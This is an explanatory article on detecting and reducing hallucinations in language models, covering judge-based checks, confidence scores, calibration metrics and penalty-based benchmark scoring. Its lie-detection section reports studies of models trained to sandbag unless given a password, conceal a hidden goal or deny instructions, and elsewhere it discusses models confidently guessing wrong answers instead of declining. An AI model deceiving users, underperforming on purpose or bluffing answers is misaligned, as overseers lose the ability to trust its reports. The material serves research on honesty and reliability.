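To estimate *s* and *f*, people check a sample of claims by hand and compare their verdicts with the judge's. A small sample can make the correction nearly useless. If the judge wrongly flags 20 of 200 true claims, the estimate of *f* is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The formula gives a true error rate of 9.5% if *f* is 6%, but zero if *f* is 14%.

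The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new text as on the sample. A judge tested on biographies may do worse on medical advice. It may also be more lenient towards text from its own model family, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues use two judges from different companies.

A second method avoids this assumption by using the text under examination. People check a random sample of the flagged claims and another of the unflagged ones. The error rate is then

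*p* = *q* × (share of flagged claims that are false) + (1 − *q*) × (share of unflagged claims that are false).

In the example, 45 of the 140 flagged claims and five of the 860 unflagged ones are false, which again comes to 5% of all claims. The unflagged sample has to be large, because a sample of 200 would contain only about one false claim on average. Checking only the flagged claims would miss every error the judge failed to flag.

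Adding a second judge can reduce false alarms. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and a claim is flagged only when both object. About 81% of the flags will then be correct, but the pair will miss 19% of the false claims, compared with 10% for one judge. The actual gain will usually be smaller, because two language models that learned from similar text and search the same web pages are likely to share mistakes.

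## Estimating doubt from the model itself

A checker sometimes has no outside evidence. The fact may be private, or a chatbot may have to answer before anyone can search for it. A program can then use the model that wrote the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, called its confidence. The program can ask the model to rate its confidence, read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, sample several answers and compare them, or run a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A checker can use these estimates to decide which claims to examine first, but they are not evidence for or against any claim.

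### How to test a confidence score

According to Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, a useful confidence score should rank correct answers above wrong ones and be calibrated. AUROC measures the ranking on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores are calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to check. Halving every score in a calibrated set keeps the ranking the same but makes the scores uncalibrated.

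To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is then

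0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

The result depends on where the groups begin and end. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, mainly use the Brier score, which needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer has a real chance *q* of being right, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

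On questions with four options, a program that guesses at random and always outputs 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that gets 80% of the questions right but always outputs 100% confidence scores 0.20, which is worse.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An early study of this approach was Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, and judged free-form answers with a method they called P(True):

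1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The program reads the probability that the model gives to "(A)" and uses it as the confidence.

The largest model's answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved the calibration. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped.

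Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The skill carried over only partly to new subjects. The largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on math word problems. Training on three more kinds of task, none of them math word problems, raised the AUROC on math word problems to 0.75.

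Users can also simply ask for a percentage, which works with any chatbot. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models from 2025 and early 2026, using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. These are some of the results:

| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
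| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst score.

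The comparison with people is weak because it used one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Another group of questions asked for a particular word from a well-known book. Some models refused to answer many of these, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers scored each refusal at 25%, as if it were a random guess.

A stated confidence can also depend on how the user asks. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered no when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer. On another question, the same model replied that it didn't know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Wang and Zhang warn that a stated confidence may reflect a speaking style learned in training. They describe a prompt that may reduce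 overconfidence by asking for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%.

### Reading token probabilities

An operator with access to a model's token probabilities can get a confidence score without running the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 77% and an answer of 20 tokens has one of 36%. Programs often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives a score equivalent to 95% per token in both cases.

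A second problem, which the correction doesn't solve, is that the probabilities also reflect the choice of words. If a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It's Paris", each wording has a probability of only about 50%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, makes both criticisms and describes research on uncertainty in language models as still largely heuristic.

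### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by measuring how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a version that needs only the answers themselves:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, with the usual randomness.
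2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model decides this.
3. Divide the size of each group by ten to get its share *p*, and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about Marie Curie's chemistry prize ten times. Six answers say 1911 in various wordings, three say 1903 and one says 1912. The semantic entropy is

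−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. An operator has to choose the entropy level that triggers a warning, preferably by testing the method on questions with known answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning. A classifier trained on the models' activations reached 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different set than the test questions. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy might be smaller for current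 models.

Mistakes in the grouping lead to wrong scores. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Long answers need extra steps, because a second biography of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a program split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model answered each question three times, and the program computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. The method needs several extra model calls for every claim.

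### Training a probe on the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **h** is the list of activations at one token, **w** and *b* are learned from labeled examples, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

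Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. The finished probe scores every token as the model writes, with no search and almost no extra computation. A second version also adds small trainable components (LoRA adapters) to the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

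The table gives the AUROC of four methods on answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type of answer | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Math solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had the largest advantage on long answers. Their training data contained no medical answers from this test and no math solutions, so they had learned more than the features of one dataset. A probe can also check text from another model if the operator runs that text through the probe's own model. The AUROC is then usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B, with AUROCs of 0.89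 to 0.96.

Errors in the labels limit how far these figures can be trusted. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labeling program found 81% of them but flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It also counted details with insufficient evidence as invented, so a correct but obscure date could be labeled a hallucination.

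Probes for invented details can miss false connections between real things, such as a real discovery credited to the wrong chemist. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. In a test where the system stopped and declined to answer when a probe's score was too high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

### Choosing a method

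Probes require access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only the model's output, using four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals, such as the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers, did well under most conditions. For open-ended questions, comparing candidate answers with one another generally worked better than scoring one answer alone. An operator should therefore test two or three methods on questions like those users will ask.

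### Errors the model is sure of

The main objection to estimating doubt from the model is that a model can be consistently wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, and a model that has learned a popular myth from its training data may repeat it every time. If all ten sampled answers give the same wrong year, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Token probabilities and stated confidence can also be as high for a myth as for a fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently.

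Probes are a partial exception because they are trained on examples that someone has checked against outside evidence. A probe can flag a consistent error if the model's activations resemble those for errors in the probe's training data, but they may not.

*HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions to which the model otherwise knew the answer. Models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. The count excludes falsehoods that a model learned as facts, so it doesn't show what share of all hallucinations are made with high certainty.

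Rewording the question exposes some confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is reworded without changing its meaning from errors that recur in every wording. Ten samples from one prompt could agree on an error of the first kind, but samples from several wordings would reveal it. Neither method would reveal an error of the second kind. The paper calls these recurring errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that change from one sample to the next, so confabulation rates from different studies may not be comparable.

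Defenders of these methods can reply that a score can be useful without catching every error. In *HACK*, many correct answers had low certainty, but correct answers were still certain more often than hallucinations were at every threshold tested, so the score sorts answers by risk.

On long factual answers, Obeso and colleagues' best probe found 72% of the invented details while flagging 10% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 names and dates were invented, a probe with those rates would flag 162. A fact-checker who looked up all 162 would find 72 errors (44%), compared with about 16 in a random sample of the same size. But a publisher who printed the other 838 unchecked would print 28 errors (3%). Statistical methods can set the threshold for flagging so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit, but only under assumptions about future questions.

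### How post-training affects calibration

Post-training, the stages after pretraining, often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people rate highly. This training tends to concentrate probability on the highest-reward responses, so the token probabilities can become too extreme.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly calibrated, but that a simple adjustment largely corrected this in three tests. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even, to 2.5. At temperature *T*, each probability becomes

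*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

If a model gives 95% to one answer and 5% to the other, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 76% and 24% without changing which answer ranks first. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that this adjustment can't correct.

The newer results concern stated confidence more than token probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention earlier research in which human feedback distorted internal probabilities, but the best chatbots in their own test, all post-trained, stated their confidence fairly well. Post-trained models can therefore be well calibrated, at least in what they say about themselves, though the wide range of scores shows that good calibration isn't automatic. Because the test compared finished products, it can't show how much of the difference comes from post-training and how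 much from model size or reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't help on every measure. GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard or high reasoning effort than at low effort. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. Its results show that training models to reason can make them worse at declining.

Developers can also use confidence as a reward during training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) combines this with a reward for accuracy, so that a model isn't rewarded for repeating one wrong answer.

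### Detecting a lie

Detecting a lie is different from detecting a falsehood, because even a perfect lie detector would not flag a false statement that the model represents as true. Semantic entropy could miss a lie, because a chatbot that gives a wrong year under pressure might give the same wrong year all ten times it is asked. Asking again without the pressure could expose the lie.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested ways of making models more honest and of detecting their lies in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. Their definition of a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it includes false statements that a model makes in momentary confusion about a fact it generally gets right. Some of the confident errors in *HACK* would therefore count as lies, but a myth that the model repeats consistently would not.

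The researchers used five settings. In two, the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. In the other three, researchers had trained a Claude model to state falsehoods or conceal something.

| Setting | False statement | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Role with an incentive to lie (from MASK) | Misstates a fact to suit the role | Answers correctly without the pressure |
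| Harmful request | Picks the wrong option when the user hints at misuse | Picks the right option when the question is neutral |
| Password | Gives wrong answers to math problems | Solves the same problems when the prompt contains the password |
| Encrypted instruction | Denies knowing of the instruction | Follows such instructions |
| Hidden goal | Denies having the goal | Acts on the goal, and reveals signs of it in unusual prompts |

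The evidence is weaker for the cases involving a password and a hidden goal. A model trained to give wrong answers unless it is given a password may have no single belief about the solution, and it is unclear how much information a model has about its own goals.

The researchers did not let the techniques use labeled examples from the settings, because people can't check the answers in the cases that matter most. On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training them to respond honestly to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%. The 27% figure is a poor measure of everyday honesty, because the researchers chose questions for the harmful-request setting that Claude Sonnet 3.7 always failed.

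One way to detect lies is to quote the conversation back to the same model in a new context and ask whether it contains false statements. In one study, this reached an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 with honesty training and an honesty prompt. It worked better than asking a follow-up question within the original conversation. On ordinary requests, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of responses, some of which contained real mistakes.

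Linear probes did poorly at this task. An earlier study had reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a probe that detected deception in Llama 3.3 70B. When Wang and colleagues tried nearly the same setup on Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 0.70, and adjusting the probe raised this only to 0.82. The probe also generalized badly to the model with the hidden goal. Wang and colleagues caution that a more dedicated effort might produce better probes. Obeso and colleagues' success with invented names is consistent with this result, because they trained their probes on labeled examples of the errors they were looking for.

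Asking a model to judge its own statements catches a false one only if the model answers differently as a judge than it did in the conversation. A model that maintains a lie in every context could pass this test, and Wang and colleagues made little effort to build such models.

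## Scoring answers when the model may decline

A model that can estimate its own confidence still needs an incentive to decline when that confidence is low. Developers choose and tune models by their test scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Their paper, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, also explains why pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge.

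### Why error-free training data don't prevent errors

The proof from the first section turns a language model into a classifier and tests it on material that is half valid texts and half random errors. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. Every error is equally likely, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test material. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. It can make two kinds of mistake:

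1. It accepts an error. The model then generates this error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test material.
2. It rejects a valid text. Suppose the rejected texts make up 10% of the training data, and therefore 5% of the test material. A model that fits its training data also puts about 10% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can take up little of this if they are few, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Most of the 10% therefore goes to errors.

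Both mistakes therefore lead to the factor of 2. With the correction terms written out, the full result is

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training data those texts make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts by a single factor would improve the fit, and training would normally make such a simple improvement.

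For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the hallucination rate as the share of statements in the training data whose fact appears only once. If the data contain 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the estimated rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. The calculation counts statements rather than people, so a person whose birthday appears 50 times accounts for 50 of the 1,000.

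The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If someone removes one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 gives the same person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that the model has never seen that person's birthday. Out of 1,000 new birthday questions, the model would have to guess on about 200. With 365 possible dates, it would probably get at most one of these right.

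This example assumes that the training data always state a date, so a model that imitates them will state one too. If the data sometimes abstain, the count of facts seen once leaves those cases out. The example also gives an estimate, not a guarantee. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues subtracts a term for chance variation,

(35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N*,

where *N* is the number of statements. For 1,000 statements this term is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the guarantee is empty. For 100 million statements it falls to about 1.5 percentage points.

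Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple program that memorizes the answers it has seen, guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions, and abstains as often as abstentions appear in the data. Its error rate is close to the estimate, so the estimate can't be much too low for this kind of fact. The OpenAI preprint also shows that a program could avoid hallucinations entirely by answering only with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declining everything else. Such a program would not fit the distribution of ordinary text, which is the goal of pretraining.

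Some errors don't involve rare facts. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. Models process text as tokens, not letters, which makes counting letters hard, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Invented references to books and articles are also common, even though publications are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

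### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund. All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context or a statement that the answer was unknown.

Most tests encourage guessing because they score models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, it would earn about 27 points and give about 9,973 wrong answers, while a model that declined every question would earn zero.

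Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chatbot responses on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points, and a fair one with some issues, which may include hallucinations, should get 5 or 6. So a chatbot could still score higher by making something up than by declining to answer.

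Web search reduces the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. Some questions have no available answer, so even a perfect search can't bring accuracy to 100%.

### How large the penalty has to be

A test can make guessing unprofitable by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

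*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats declining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and adding *pt* to both sides leaves *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

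A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for declining and 0 for an error. If *t* is 0.75, a model again gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Neither idea is new. In 1970, C. K. Chow analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. The American SAT and India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, have subtracted points for wrong answers.

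The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to the published percentages.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
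| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher than o4-mini, but a program that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero.

### Stating the penalty in the question

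A penalty is unfair if the model wasn't given the scoring rule, since a student would also answer differently after learning how an exam treats mistakes. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. The question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. If there is no penalty, the note is an instruction to make a best guess.

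The best strategy under every rule is then to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The preprint calls this behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it without asking the model for a confidence percentage, by repeating the test with different thresholds and comparing the numbers of correct and wrong answers. If the test doesn't state the threshold, the penalty affects which model scores best, with higher penalties favoring models that decline more often.

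Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such notes to the major existing tests instead of creating more hallucination tests. They give the example of chatbots that begin too many replies with "Certainly". One test can discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. But a model that declines to answer loses points on nearly every major test, and a few hallucination tests can't make up for that loss.

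For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini and got somewhat different results from those in the table above. Under the ordinary rules, o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. When both models were told in the question that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and scored 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

This run also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with about 43% of the answers it gave under the ordinary rules.

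### The case study of four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in February 2026. The method works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
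3. If they are, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it. A penalty of zero means ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
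| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models (first column), so a developer who cares about accuracy would omit the check. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score, including those for penalties of 3 and 9.

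Part of this result comes from the design. When the stated penalty was zero, the program asked the model to pick the better of its two answers and never declined, which can hardly lower accuracy. The second column also shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. The scores without the check are therefore better evidence for stating the rule. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it knew that wrong answers had no penalty, so its ordinary accuracy had understated what it knew.

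The models declined more often as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question, even though their instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so they warn against reading the table as a controlled comparison of the models. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which made one of the models.

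### Coverage and the error rate among answers

A score combines how often a model answers with how often its answers are wrong. To see the two separately, a tester can calculate

coverage = answers given / all questions,

error rate among answers = wrong answers / answers given.

In OpenAI's first comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got 54% of those answers wrong, while o4-mini answered 99% and got 76% of those wrong.

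If a model has a confidence score for each answer, the operator can choose the coverage by having the program give only the most confident answers. The curve of error rate against coverage shows every available tradeoff. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the tester sorts the answers into five groups of 20, from most to least confident. The groups contain 19, 16, 12, 7 and 2 correct answers.

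| Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 18 | 16 |
| 40% | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 47 | 13 | 22% | 34 | 8 |
| 80% | 54 | 26 | 32.5% | 28 | −24 |
| 100% | 56 | 44 | 44% | 12 | −76 |

Accuracy is highest at full coverage. Of these five coverage levels, 60% scores best with a penalty of 1, and 40% scores best with a penalty of 3. The rows use the same model and differ only in when the operator has it answer.

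The shape of the curve depends on how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. If it doesn't separate them at all, the error rate stays around 44% at every coverage, and declining removes correct and wrong answers in equal proportion. Curves for two models can cross, so one model may be better for a search engine that answers nearly everything and the other for a medical tool that answers only when confidence is very high.

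For each model in the case study, the scores obtained without stating the rule give two points on such a tradeoff. Accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1 is the share of wrong answers. The model declined the questions that it answered neither correctly nor wrongly.

| Model | Coverage without → with the check | Error rate among answers without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
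| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check roughly halved the error rate of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 but helped Claude Opus 4.5 much less. Claude already declined about a third of the questions on its own, and many of its remaining errors were apparently consistent, so comparing answers couldn't catch them.

### AA-Omniscience and its current results

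The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that subtracts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It originally had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The net score is

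100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining counts as zero. This is a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that at first only four of 40 models scored above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its high accuracy. Shortly before Gemini 3 Pro's release, Artificial Analysis (2025) had noted that Anthropic's models owed their positions to giving few wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models relied on giving many correct ones.

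Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) describes a revision from October 2026 that removed questions most models had come to answer correctly. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the old one because the remaining questions are harder. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions).

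The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. It is easy to confuse with the error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model answered. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has an error rate of 1% but a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, even though it is useless because it answers nothing.

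Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis gives enough figures on Carbon and Fable 5.1 to estimate the rest.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
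| Net score (penalty 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. When Carbon didn't answer correctly, it usually declined or gave a partial answer. A user who can check every answer quickly may prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for one who can't. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it is not among the top three by net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

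A lower hallucination rate doesn't have to come with lower accuracy. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. This makes it unlikely that many developers had trained specifically on the public questions.

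### Who sets the penalty

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The direction of the error also matters for the elevator, since a limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. No single penalty fits both questions, and the developers of competing models would probably never agree on one.

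In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the test states them. This works for a test because it measures whether a model can adjust to any threshold. It doesn't settle what the model should do when a user states no threshold, and they acknowledge that users rarely state one. A model could learn to be careful only when a note about penalties appears, so testers should also measure how often it gives wrong answers without the note. Developers still have to choose a default level of caution.

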